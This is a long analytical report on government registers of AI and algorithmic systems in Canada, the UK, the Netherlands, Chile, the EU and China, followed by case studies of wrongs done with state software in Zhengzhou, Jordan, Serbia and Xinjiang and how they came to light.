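Canada's government published its first federal AI register in November 2025. Each of the 409 entries has fields for the system's name, description, main users, status, capabilities, data sources and results, the department responsible, the developer or supplier, and the collections of personal records it uses. One entry describes Fuzzy Search, also called SSAName3, which the Canada Border Services Agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Fuzzy search software looks for near matches, so a search for "Mohammed" also finds "Muhamad". The middle column of the table draws on *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026).

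| Field | What the agency discloses | What a stopped traveller would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Name and department | Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, Canada Border Services Agency | Whether the software played any part in the decision to stop them |
| Description | It flags high-risk travellers and goods | What counts as high risk |
| Data sources | Several datasets, whose records the software indexes, scores and ranks | How close a match has to be, and how often it is the wrong person |
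| Personal records | 28 collections, more than any other system in the register | Which record matched, and how to correct it |
| Supplier | An outside company | Whether the agency can check the supplier's software |

Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the entry about what officers do with a flag. An officer may be free to ignore it or may have to search the person.

The entry is more useful to other readers. A member of parliament can learn from it that the system exists and ask the minister about it, and a lawyer can cite it in court. Such an entry would have helped Glukhin, who had to persuade judges that the Moscow police had used face recognition on him at all. The register is also meant for officials, since the Canadian government hopes it will stop departments from building the same system twice.

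Chile's recommended format is closer to what the traveller needs, because it asks agencies to explain which factors lead to a refusal, where people can complain and whether they can object to an automated decision. Only three of the bodies the council examined publish such entries. One lists a dedicated complaint channel for its scoring of households, and the other two list only their general contact details. Dutch entries show when the agency last changed the text and which impact assessments it has done, so a reader knows which documents to request.

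### What 409 entries show

Das and colleagues counted the answers in the fixed fields and coded the free text for what the algorithm does, which administrative process surrounds it, and how much judgement it leaves to staff. One researcher did the first coding, and all four settled doubtful cases by discussion. They did not measure how often separate coders would agree, so their counts from the fixed fields are firmer evidence than their interpretation of the free text.

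Government employees are the intended users of 86% of the systems. Departments were still developing 44% of them and had 39% in regular use. Outside suppliers built 38%, and Microsoft supplied 46 systems. About 21% use personal information, and departments did not specify the data for 24%. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in the register.

Much of the free text is about saving time. Some departments openly describe a system as a pilot, but others write about accuracy and reliability without mentioning possible errors. According to its entry, a tool that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers works "when certain criteria are met", but the entry doesn't give the criteria. Departments rarely explain how they train staff to recognise a wrong result. Few entries mention a completed impact assessment, although a federal directive requires one for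 automated decisions. An earlier count cited by Das and colleagues found published assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Chinook has drawn public criticism for years. The immigration department may have left it out or listed it under another name, but either way an applicant who searches for it by name will not find it.

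Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as a reliable tool rather than as a source of decisions that people can contest. The entries support this conclusion about the register but provide little evidence about the departments that filled them in. The form has no field for error rates, training or review by staff, so a department that is careful about all three would leave the same gaps as one that neglects them. The government could fix this by adding those fields. Systems missing from the register are a harder problem, because only people who already know about a system will notice that it is missing.

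### Gaps in the British, Dutch and Chilean lists

The United Kingdom calls its register the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Publishing records became mandatory for central government in 2025, and there were 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The government met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool its departments had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover the departments' attached public bodies or any tools the departments had missed. The records vary widely in importance. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives as examples a tool that selects vehicle-testing garages for inspection and the supercomputer that produces weather forecasts.

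The Dutch register had 1,450 entries on 5 June 2026, 40% more than eleven months earlier, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Agencies had classed 41 of the systems as high-risk AI and 653 as "impactful", and more than half of the entries were in neither category. Ministries had agreed to list at least all their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, according to a government letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official publications. The register may list only 41 high-risk systems because few exist, because ministries are late, or because agencies class their own systems too leniently.

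Nobody has a reliable count of the algorithms in use, so the share the register covers is uncertain. The Open State Foundation's *Maatschappelijke partners presenteren 5 sterren-model* (December 2024) put the share at 2% of impactful algorithms. As of 2025, the tax administration had found 84 impactful algorithms and published 35 entries, some of which covered several algorithms, while customs had published all 48 of its own. The benefits department, which handled the payments in the childcare scandal, planned to finish only in 2026, according to another letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen.

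About two in five of the 342 Dutch municipalities, including Maastricht, Dordrecht and Zwolle, had published nothing by June 2026, as had 23 of the 25 regional health services. Readers cannot tell whether a town that published nothing uses no such software or has not yet listed it. In Chile, seven bodies had opened a section on algorithms to state that they had none. Such a statement is more useful than a blank because someone can later prove it false.

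Chile's council tested its register by asking 18 public bodies for documents about their systems. Ten reported a total of 14 systems, and nine of the ten still had a system in use. Only three of those nine had listed anything publicly. The other six included the consumer protection service, the electoral service and the education ministry, whose algorithm assigns children to schools. Two offices in the health ministry each passed the council's request to the other. Only five of the ten handed over the rules or criteria for any of their systems, and only four had reports on results or an audit.

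The council had chosen whom to ask partly from a repository that researchers at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez maintain. It documents 117 systems across the Chilean state, according to the Ministerio de Ciencia, which supports the project. The council could use this list from outside government to see what was missing from the official one. Entries on the official list are voluntary, but making them mandatory would not guarantee that they were useful. Since February 2025, Australia has required federal agencies to publish statements on their use of AI, and ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many of them as hard to find or uninformative.

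### Police and border systems

The European Union's AI Act requires public bodies to enter their high-risk systems in a database that is mostly open to the public. Entries for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and independent national supervisors can open. These entries also omit the description of the system's data and logic and the summaries of impact assessments, both of which other public bodies must provide.

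The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows agencies to withhold details that could hinder law enforcement, harm a company's commercial interests or help people cheat a process. The Dutch defence ministry wrote in a 2025 letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen that if it found high-risk or impactful systems, it would first examine whether it could publish them. In Chile, the public health insurer and the social security regulator refused to release their criteria for examining sick-leave claims because disclosure would hamper their inspections.

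Their reason has some force, since a doctor who sells false sick notes would benefit from knowing what triggers an alert. But publishing that the system exists, who supplied it and how often it wrongly flags honest patients would not help that doctor much. Exemptions for police systems also leave out a large share of government AI. Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos (2025), a project at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia that compiles lists of government AI from outside government, found that 41% of the systems it lists serve law enforcement.

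### China's filing system

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching such a service, a company must send the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, a description, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. In August 2022 the CAC published the first 30 filings, from companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

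The public versions of filings in China's algorithm registry were usually a single page. The social network Weibo said it ranked trending searches by adding three kinds of popularity and multiplying the total by an interaction rate, which an outsider could have guessed. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, used screenshots in the companies' manual to work out what else the regulator receives.

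| Subject | What the company tells the regulator | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| How the algorithm works | Its type, the strategy behind it, and its risks and safeguards | A few general sentences |
| Data | The name and source of each training dataset, and whether the algorithm uses personal data such as faces | No list of datasets |
| Security | A self-assessment | Nothing |

The regulator apparently does not receive the code. Its officials may also have trouble understanding what they do receive, since ByteDance staff reportedly had to use metaphors to explain the company's algorithms to them.

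Specialists disagreed about whether China's AI filing system was a simple registration or in effect a licence. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers, explains that there are two procedures. The original filing is largely a formality. Chatbots and other generative AI for the public go through a second procedure, in which companies submit lists of blocked keywords and test questions and give officials an account to try the model before launch. Officials may send it back several times until they are satisfied, above all with its political content. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell which models it held up or why.

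Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative tools on the public lists in April 2025. Organisations with ties to the state had filed about 22% of them, and 115 served government or legal purposes, such as answering questions about public services. The count of 115 is approximate, because the AI model DeepSeek sorted the tools and a person checked only a sample. Citizens can therefore find out that a city runs a chatbot, but the filing rules do not cover a welfare office's risk score or a police watchlist, because these are not services to the public and do not influence public opinion.

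### The guidelines on large models in government

In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning commission issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. The guidelines cover large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and suggest 13 uses, including drafting documents, analysing surveillance video and giving law enforcement officers recommendations on a case. They are a "basic reference" for officials and set no penalty for departments that ignore them.

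Departments should use only models that have gone through the CAC's filing procedure for common tasks such as answering questions and drafting. They may train their own for specialised work such as law enforcement. County governments should in principle use models from the level of government above instead of building their own. Each province should run a shared platform and keep a "unified ledger" of its computing power, government models and datasets. The ledger's main purpose is to avoid waste, and the text does not provide for it to include decisions or the people they affect.

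Checks on how officials use the models come under other headings:

- Departments should test models before launch and then monitor their accuracy.
- They should keep logs of use and audit them regularly.
- For services to the public, they should take reasonable measures against false output. Review by a person is one option, alongside automatic filters and comparing the answers of several models.
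- AI should have a merely "supportive" role, and the screen should warn users of its limits.

Limiting AI to a supporting role may weaken a person's position, even though it sounds protective. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people refuse important decisions made solely by a machine. If an official formally signs each decision, the agency can argue that this right does not apply, even if the official approves every recommendation from the model.

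The guidelines do not mention a procedure for appealing against a decision or a public list of the models in use. People can still use China's general procedures for challenging official decisions, if they know there is something to challenge. The nearest thing to a complaint procedure is a system for collecting users' feedback, which departments should use to improve the model. The news media's role differs from that of the Dutch reporters because departments should draw on the media's experience of reviewing content to approve training data.

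### Whether a register helps without a press

No study seems to have tested a register in a country without a free press. But a register is partly useful even without outside readers, because an agency has to go through its software to write the entries. A ministry can then see which contracts overlap and which systems nobody has assessed. Chinese provinces could get the same benefit from their ledgers without publishing anything.

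But outside pressure often makes agencies do this work. The Dutch parliament passed a motion asking ministries to register new high-risk systems immediately. The minister explained the police entry on CAS only after a newspaper and a member of parliament had raised it. Where nobody can apply such pressure, an agency risks little by leaving its entry vague.

Other readers can partly replace reporters. In Chile, a public body compared the register with what agencies were using. A similar body could in principle do this in an electoral autocracy if the government allowed it to publish the result. Foreigners can also read a register. The analysts who studied China's public filings worked for organisations abroad. They learned a good deal about the industry, such as how many companies were competing, but not whether any system had treated people unfairly, because the filings don't contain that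 information.

Publishing China's emissions data also did little good until volunteers checked it. But those readings showed violations the volunteers could complain about, whereas a typical register entry gives only a system's name. Without a press to read it, a register would therefore need some other regular reader and entries with error figures.

Officials might make less honest entries in a public register. In Vietnam, putting delegates' questions to ministers online may have made the delegates more cautious. An official who publishes a system's high error rate takes a similar risk, and can avoid it by describing the system in terms as general as Weibo's.

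### A list for citizens and a list for the centre

A public register and an internal ledger can list the same systems but expose different wrongs. The table is based on the assumptions that the internal ledger comes with the logs the Chinese guidelines recommend and that central officials read them.

| Kind of wrong | List for citizens | List for the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | People learn that software may have been involved and can ask for a review | Officials can find errors by rechecking decisions, if they want to know |
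| Local abuse | Little, because an entry describes the system and not how an office uses it | Offices with unusual patterns stand out |
| Ordered abuse | At most that the system exists | A full record, which stays with those who gave the order unless someone leaks it |

Shared models make local abuse easier to detect. Suppose that 100 counties use the same benefits model, that it flags 1,000 families in each, and that staff typically stop payments to 300 of them. Chance alone would rarely push that number above 345. If one county stops payments to 450, the model cannot be the reason, because every county uses the same one. The families there may be different, or the staff may be careless or corrupt, so the province has good reason to send an inspector.

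The same comparison would miss a fault in the model. If it wrongly flags seasonal workers everywhere, each county's 300 will include some of them and no county will look unusual. To find the error, the province would have to recheck a sample of decisions or listen to the workers. A public entry would help the workers more, because families in different counties could discover that the same software had flagged them, but autocratic governments worry about that kind of contact.

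A county that misuses a system has reason to leave it out of the ledger, just as officials in J. Prefecture kept complaints from the province. If the model runs on the province's own platform, which records every use, the province does not have to rely on what the county reports. But if a police chief buys face recognition software from a local company and runs it on an office computer, its use will not appear in those logs. Comparing the ledger with procurement payments would reveal some of these purchases.

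The closed section of the EU's database falls between a public register and an internal record. Citizens cannot read it, but a supervisor from outside the police can open it and investigate. This is a safeguard as long as the supervisor is independent. If the government has taken control of the supervisor, the closed section is in effect an internal record for the central government.

Internal records can still serve the public later, if they survive until a new government or a commission of inquiry opens the files. Chile's science ministry told the council that it had no contract, progress report or other document on its "Open Data Robot", because the staff of a minister who left in March 2022 had developed it.

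## Case reports: how wrongs done with government systems came to light

People in China, Jordan and Serbia have exposed wrongs done with government software, without help from any register. Bank customers compared the colours on their phones, welfare claimants took refusal letters to a legal aid group, and a security firm took apart an app that Chinese police used. Four such cases range from mistakes to government-ordered abuse, and the results for the people harmed also varied widely.

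### Red health codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan, a province in central China, stopped customers from withdrawing money. Many of the depositors lived in other provinces. Some protested in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in late May, and others planned to gather there on 13 June.

At the time, China controlled movement with health codes, which an app displayed in green, yellow or red. A red code meant that the holder was infected or had been close to someone who was, and it barred them from trains and public buildings. Around the day of the planned gathering, depositors who arrived in Zhengzhou and scanned the code at the station found that their health codes had turned red.

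*Henan authorities to investigate suspected abuse of health code system* (2022), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, describes a depositor surnamed Deng who was at home in another province and had not been to Henan for two weeks. Someone in the depositors' chat group shared the Zhengzhou station's code, Deng scanned it, and his health code turned red too. This test ruled out exposure to the virus in Zhengzhou as the reason, and anyone in the group could repeat it.

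Depositors complained online, to reporters and to government hotlines. Yicai, a financial news outlet, reported the red codes on Tuesday 14 June, and many codes turned green again the same day. Meanwhile, Zhengzhou's hotline said that the city had not issued the red codes and could not deal with them. The provincial data bureau said that it processed the data but had no say over who got which colour. The province's party discipline commission forwarded the complaints to the health commission. Zhengzhou's own discipline commission opened an inquiry on Friday and announced the results the following Wednesday, 22 June.

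According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, the inquiry found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, 871 of them while they were outside Henan. Feng Xianbin, who ran a department of the city's epidemic command centre, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, had decided to assign the codes and told two officials and a manager at a city data company to do it. The party dismissed Feng from his posts and demoted Zhang with a serious warning. The other three received demerits.

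Nine days had passed since the planned gathering. The case fits the models of tolerated criticism, in which a ruler lets the press expose minor officials. Here the officials had also damaged something the leadership valued. Thornton recounts in *Grid Meets Web* that Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, warned that misuse of the codes could threaten the legitimacy of the government's Covid policy.

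The inquiry's announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Chen Zhi, a Shanghai lawyer, told Sixth Tone that the banks should answer for disclosing personal information, but that it was unclear whether the regulators were also liable. The penalties were party and civil service discipline, and any legal case would need a further investigation. Thornton mentions a resident who filed an administrative petition against the provincial health authority after three days with a red code. No court appears to have ruled publicly on the matter.

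The inquiry also concluded that Feng and Zhang had acted without authorisation. That may be true, but the commission that reached this conclusion was under the city's party leadership, and no outsider could check whether anyone more senior had known.

On 7 July some depositors' codes turned red again. A woman in Shandong province told Sixth Tone that hers turned green within minutes of her call to Zhengzhou's hotline (*Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022). Another depositor said that about 400 depositors had been planning to arrive in the city the next day. The city's data bureau blamed a system upgrade, and the province's health hotline gave a similar explanation, according to Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'* (2022).

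If a failed upgrade had turned the codes red, it should also have affected people with no money in the banks. The red codes in the news reports all belonged to depositors, including the ten or so in Feng Hao's Yicai article, *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (2022). But reporters were talking to depositors, so this is weak evidence of a second round of abuse. A commentary in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, called for severe punishment. The authorities do not seem to have published any findings about the July codes.

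Protesting remained unsafe after the red codes ended. The discipline commission had punished officials for misusing the health code but had not established a right to demonstrate. In July several thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where, according to Thornton, police and men in white shirts beat many of them and put dozens in hospital.

China stopped requiring health codes in most places in December 2022. Caixin Global's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024) reported that Zhang was back in a senior post two years after the punishment, as party secretary of Zhengzhou's culture and tourism bureau. Bloomberg's *China's Promotion of Disgraced Covid Official Sparks Backlash* (2024) notes that the job matched Zhang's old rank and that a serious warning blocks promotion for at most two years. An official who expects to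 recover their rank within two years has less reason to fear being caught.

The health codes followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but officials could misuse an AI system in the same way. Thornton explains that local governments could change the rules that produced the colours, add their own data and read what the app collected. Officials in Suzhou, for example, had engineers alter the program to track particular groups, including the city's 8 million migrants. An office that runs a risk model can similarly move a threshold, add names to a watchlist or overwrite a result.

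The main difference is that everyone in China could see their own colour and knew roughly what red meant. If police had stopped people at the station because of a hidden score, Deng could not have run the test from home, and the depositors might never have known that they had all been flagged.

### Jordan's ranking of poor families

Jordan is a monarchy whose king appoints the government. Its Takaful programme, which the National Aid Fund has run since 2019, pays poor families between 40 and 136 dinars a month ($56 to $192). The fund first removes households that do not meet basic conditions. It then uses 57 indicators, such as family size, housing and electricity use, to estimate how poor the remaining households are and ranks them. It accepts the poorest until the places run out. More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022.

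The main outside investigation is Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023). Between October 2021 and April 2023, its researchers conducted 70 interviews, 45 of them with people who had applied for support. They also read 395 posts and comments in two Facebook groups, met the fund's managers and wrote to the World Bank, which finances the programme. The fund refused to release the full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and constantly changing. It was unclear whether the formula learned from data, but it scores people, and its errors are of a kind that any scoring system can make.

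| Rule in the formula | How it can misjudge a family |
|---|---|
| Using more electricity and water suggests a higher income | Poor families often live in badly insulated flats and own old appliances, so they use more electricity |
| Owning a car lowers a family's chances, and a car less than five years old rules it out | Villagers need old cars to fetch water, and some records still list cars that people have given away |
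| Only Jordanian citizens count towards family size | A Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and three children counts as a household of one |
| If applicants declare a higher income than the formula estimates, the higher figure counts | Some applicants overstated their income because the form rejected their real expenses |

The last of these errors came from a measure against false claims. After an audit found applicants who declared no income but high expenses, the fund limited the expenses applicants could declare to about 20% more than their income. Abdelhameed, who worked in a coffee shop in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month and spent 460. He got his application through by understating his expenses. If he had entered all 460, he would have had to claim an income of about 380, and the formula would have treated him as better off than he was.

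The rule on citizens is different because it was a choice. Jordanian law does not let women pass on their nationality to their children as men can, and the fund confirmed that it counts only Jordanians. These families therefore rank low because of the rule, not by mistake, and better data would not help them.

Between January and October 2022, the fund received about 100,000 appeals from applicants, or about 934 for each of the 107 employees working on Takaful. Its call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month, or about 100 per operator each working day. The fund reported a response rate of 98%, but one woman who appealed was told only that the decision stood, with no reason given.

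Human Rights Watch could not say how often the formula was wrong. Its interviews were not a random sample, and because there were places for fewer than a third of applicants, even a perfect ranking would leave many poor families without money. It objects to ranking applicants at all and wants benefits for everyone in a category, such as all children or all old people. An audit of the formula could not settle that policy dispute.

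Foreign media covered the findings widely. AP's *Rights group* (2023) reported the charge that the algorithm was "flawed", and Texas Public Radio (2023) broadcast an interview with the researcher Amos Toh, then a World Bank statement calling the programme a lifeline for the poorest.

The fund told Human Rights Watch that only a newer car or a business worth 3,000 dinars or more would exclude a family outright, and that about a quarter of the families it paid owned cars. The Bank defended Takaful as one of the country's most cost-effective anti-poverty programmes. It said it was working with the fund to refine the formula and expected to disclose an evaluation in July 2023. It also said the fund was looking for ways to warn families before their payments stopped.

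Before the report, the fund had already stopped using the formula to set the size of payments, after people complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing. Families could see their payments on a bank statement and compare them with their neighbours'. The fund kept the ranking, which remained hidden.

### The lender's leverage in Jordan

The World Bank has had many chances to ask for more openness. It put $2.46 million into Jordan's National Unified Registry, the database behind the ranking, which dates from 2013. Two loans in 2018 and 2019 totalled $2 billion, including $200 million for better social assistance, and the Bank later led a $1.014 billion package for emergency payments during the pandemic. The abbreviations in the World Bank's *Jordan Emergency Cash Transfer COVID-19 Response Project Second Additional Financing* include "performance-based conditions" and a "verification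 agent". Under such conditions, a lender releases money once the borrower achieves an agreed result and someone checks it.

A lender could use such a condition to require a yearly error rate, measured on a random sample of refused families, or the publication of the 57 indicators. Human Rights Watch recommended that the Bank audit the algorithms in all the programmes it finances and publish the results. Audits of a project's accounts are a much more familiar requirement. The *ECT Project Audit TOR 2025 2026*, from Jordan's Ministry of Planning and International Cooperation, sets terms for an audit of the emergency payments project. Accountants can establish that the money reached the families on the list without checking whether the right families were on it.

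Withholding money is a poor threat in this case. The Bank told Human Rights Watch that 99.7% of the pandemic project's cost went directly to families, which leaves about $3 million for running and overseeing it. Suspending payments because the formula was secret would have first hurt the people it had correctly picked. Setting conditions on new loans, before any family depends on the money, would do less harm.

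The Bank is also a poor substitute for an independent auditor, because it helped to build the system. Its staff advised the fund on the formula and ran a simulation in which the ranking matched household poverty well. The Bank may still want to know about errors that waste its money, but a finding that poverty ranking does not work in Jordan would also count against its advice to dozens of other countries. The number of countries with registries of this type rose from 23 to 60 between 2013 and 2022.

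The World Bank has continued lending to Jordan. In October 2024 its *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* reported that the registry was still ranking applicants by poverty and that the government had approved its use for five more services, including health insurance and help for disabled people. An error in the registry could therefore affect a family's access to these services as well as its Takaful payment. According to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*, the Bank had paid out $111 million of a newer $400 million programme, and the government planned to launch a new social registry by June 2026, about six months late.

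### Serbia's social card

Serbia's social card is a database that has, since March 2022, collected data on benefit claimants and their relatives from the tax office, the interior ministry, the employment service and other bodies. Once or twice a month, software compares these data with local welfare offices' files. If it finds a difference that might affect a family's benefits, it notifies the office and tells staff what to do. Like Robodebt in Australia, the system matches records and does not learn from data, but staff act on an automatic flag that the family has not seen.

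Trifković, Marinković and colleagues (2025) work for the A 11 Initiative, a Belgrade rights group that gives legal help to people who lose their benefits. *A System Adverse to the Poor* describes the case of one client, D. B., who occasionally sold waste paper and cardboard and had never earned more than 2,000 dinars (about €17) a month from it. The database showed 61,240 dinars for September 2023. To earn that much at the prices of the time, he would have had to collect more than 21 tons of cardboard that month. The welfare office stopped his assistance.

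Petar, the father of a schoolgirl, lost his family's assistance in May 2024 because the database listed three cars in his disabled wife's name. Two of them had gone to a scrapyard, and their registrations had expired in 2011 and 2013. He told this to the office, which recorded his statement in its decision but still refused him assistance.

Short deadlines for handling notifications encourage staff to stop payments before hearing from the family. Some social workers add a written note and postpone the decision, but the notification may reappear. Others told the A 11 Initiative that the system had made their work easier because they no longer had to collect documents.

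A 11 Initiative obtains the number of people on financial social assistance through freedom of information requests. Its *Social Card continues to push poor people out* (2026) gives the latest figures.

| Date | People on assistance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2022 | 211,266 | |
| 1 January 2023 | 182,773 | −28,493 |
| 31 December 2023 | 167,160 | −15,613 |
| 1 March 2025 | 152,982 | −14,178 |
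| 1 March 2026 | 150,226 | −2,756 |

The A 11 Initiative says that more than 60,000 people have lost their right to assistance. That figure matches the net fall in recipients, 61,040, which also reflects deaths, new jobs and new claims. Offices may have stopped payments to more or fewer people than this, and it is unknown how many people lost payments wrongly. But almost half of the fall came in the first eleven months, during which the database began operating. This timing suggests that the new checks played a part.

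Claimants have filed only 1,818 appeals since the database began, about three for every hundred people in the net fall. D. B.'s case suggests that so few appeals may not mean most decisions were right. He had planned to appeal, but the welfare office offered him a one-off payment not to, and he needed the money. Trifković and colleagues give only this one example, so it is unclear how common such offers are, but they can lower an office's appeal count without correcting anything.

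The group has tried several routes to a remedy, and its quickest success came from a letter. Under Serbian law, income from seasonal work does not affect assistance, but the ministry's forms counted it. The group wrote to the minister in March 2023, and the ministry corrected the forms by early June. Even so, an office in the town of Vranje refused a family in January 2024 because of money from picking raspberries, and in November another office refused a family for income from sorting peppers.

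In July 2022, however, the ministry refused a request for the algorithm and source code, calling the code its property and a business secret. The information commissioner, who hears appeals against official secrecy, overturned the refusal and sent the case back. The ministry refused again, and the commissioner overturned that decision too. After another refusal, the group filed a third appeal in April 2024, waited almost a year and then sued over the commissioner's failure to rule. If losing an appeal only obliges a ministry to decide again, it can lose every appeal and still keep the code secret.

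The State Audit Institution examined the database in August 2024. It found security weaknesses, no plan for system failures, and a maintenance company that could view sensitive personal data without any rules on access. It put the cost since 2022 at about 657 million dinars (€5.6 million). The findings are useful, and they came from a state auditor in a country whose government is under criticism for how it treats its critics. But like most AI audits elsewhere, this one examined how the system was managed and did not establish how many families it had wronged.

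In April 2022 the A 11 Initiative also asked the Constitutional Court to review the Social Card Law. That November a coalition of human rights organisations sent the court a legal opinion supporting the request, according to ESCR-Net, a network that coordinated the coalition. The court had not ruled by 3 June 2026. The delay need not be political, since the court was also slow in another welfare case. According to A 11 Initiative's *Constitutional Court Rejects the Initiative to Review the Constitutionality of Article 25* (2022), the group challenged a different benefits law in October 2018 and learned in June 2022 that the court had rejected the challenge.

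The court can act faster when it chooses to. In June 2024 it suspended the entire Gender Equality Law while it considered objections to it, some from Serbia's ombudsman. A similar suspension would have protected people on assistance during the four-year wait.

Foreign critics have mostly supported the group. Amnesty International published a critical report in December 2023, noting that the World Bank had helped to fund this system too. In June 2024 the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, ECRI, recommended a thorough review of automated decisions on benefits, involving equality bodies and civil society, because of the effect on Roma. Both could draw on cases that a domestic organisation had documented, which made their reports more specific. Such detail depends on domestic groups being able to work. In 2026 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called on the Serbian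 authorities to stop reprisals, surveillance and smear campaigns against people involved in the country's recent protests.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

From about 2017 the Chinese government held large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities in camps in Xinjiang. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flagged people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch first described the platform in February 2018, and then obtained a copy of the app that officers carried on their phones.

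The organisation hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer the app by working back from the finished program to its instructions. The resulting report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019), showed that the app prompted officers to record details such as a person's blood type, height and religious practice. The app listed 36 types of people to watch and treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. It also assigned officers tasks, such as finding out why a household was using an unusual amount of electricity. Much of the logic was simple. For example, police were to look into any driver who was not the car's registered owner.

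Because they had the code, the researchers did not need access to the region or cooperation from the police. But an app shows what officers enter and receive, and very little about what happens to people afterwards or how the central system weighs its data. Code can also be misleading. Human Rights Watch later corrected its account of the app's face recognition software after establishing that the software did not work.

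In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked internal bulletins from Xinjiang. According to one, a government surveillance platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to internment camps. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list from Aksu prefecture, also in Xinjiang, that gave reasons for more than 2,000 detentions. Many of the reasons were lawful acts, such as wearing a veil or using a file-sharing app.

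The Chinese government called the documents fabrications and the camps vocational training centres. In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment based partly on interviews with 40 people who had lived in the region. It described the police's data systems and concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. That October the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the report. No international court has taken up the matter.

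Other governments imposed the consequences. In 2019 the United States barred exports of American technology to Xinjiang's police and several Chinese surveillance companies, and in 2020 it placed financial sanctions on the police and senior officials. Chinese officials announced in December 2019 that everyone in the centres had "graduated", though many people had by then received long prison sentences. It is hard to know how much foreign pressure influenced the closures, because the Chinese government may have considered the camps' work finished. In August 2024 the UN office said that many of the laws and policies it had criticised were still in place.

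The Associated Press reported in December 2019 that officials in Xinjiang were responding to the leaks by deleting data, destroying documents and tightening control over information. There is no public sign that anyone in China has been punished for running the platform, and outsiders do not know in what form police are using it in 2026.

### The four cases compared

| | Zhengzhou | Jordan | Serbia | Xinjiang |
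|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of wrong | Local abuse, by the official account | Mistakes, and a deliberate rule on citizenship | Mistakes that saved the state money | Ordered abuse |
| Who found it | Depositors | Applicants and Human Rights Watch | Claimants and the A 11 Initiative | Human Rights Watch and people who leaked files |
| Who published it | Depositors online and Chinese media | Human Rights Watch and foreign media | The A 11 Initiative and Amnesty International | Human Rights Watch and foreign media |
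| Who judged it | The city's party discipline commission | No independent body | State auditors, on management only; the Constitutional Court has not ruled | The UN human rights office, which cannot enforce its findings |
| What changed | Five people punished within days | The Bank promised an evaluation | The ministry corrected its forms on seasonal work | Foreign sanctions; tighter secrecy in Xinjiang |
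| Position in 2026 | Codes abolished; one official back at the old rank since 2024 | The Bank is still lending, and a new registry was due by June | 150,226 people on assistance, down from 211,266 | No known punishment in China |

The differences between these cases fit the idea that a government acts on the wrongs it wants to stop. Local officials who had embarrassed the leadership were quickly punished, while the police in Xinjiang, who were carrying out national policy, went unpunished. The governments of Jordan and Serbia corrected details they could easily concede but kept the systems.

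The four cases also differ in how easily victims could recognise the wrong, which might explain as much. Every depositor saw a red screen, knew it was false and could tell hundreds of others in a chat group. Families in Jordan and Serbia were far more numerous, but each had received a refusal that might have been correct. A fair test would need a local abuse that victims could not recognise, or a national mistake that they could. Robodebt was of the second kind, and it took a court to end it.

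No ombudsman uncovered any of the four wrongs. Of the official bodies, the Serbian auditors came closest to examining a system, more than two years after the A 11 Initiative challenged it. Foreign organisations did most of the work of uncovering the wrongs in the two cases where local groups had the least room to work. This is consistent with the statistics on shaming, in which publicity helped mainly when someone inside the country could use it.

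### Wrongs that never surfaced

A wrong becomes a case report only if someone notices it, dares to speak and finds a publisher. Suppose a country has 100 local abuses and 100 abuses ordered by its leadership in a year, and 10% of the local ones come to light but only 1% of the ordered ones. A researcher who collects the published cases will find ten local abuses and one ordered by the leadership, and may wrongly conclude that the leadership is rarely to blame.

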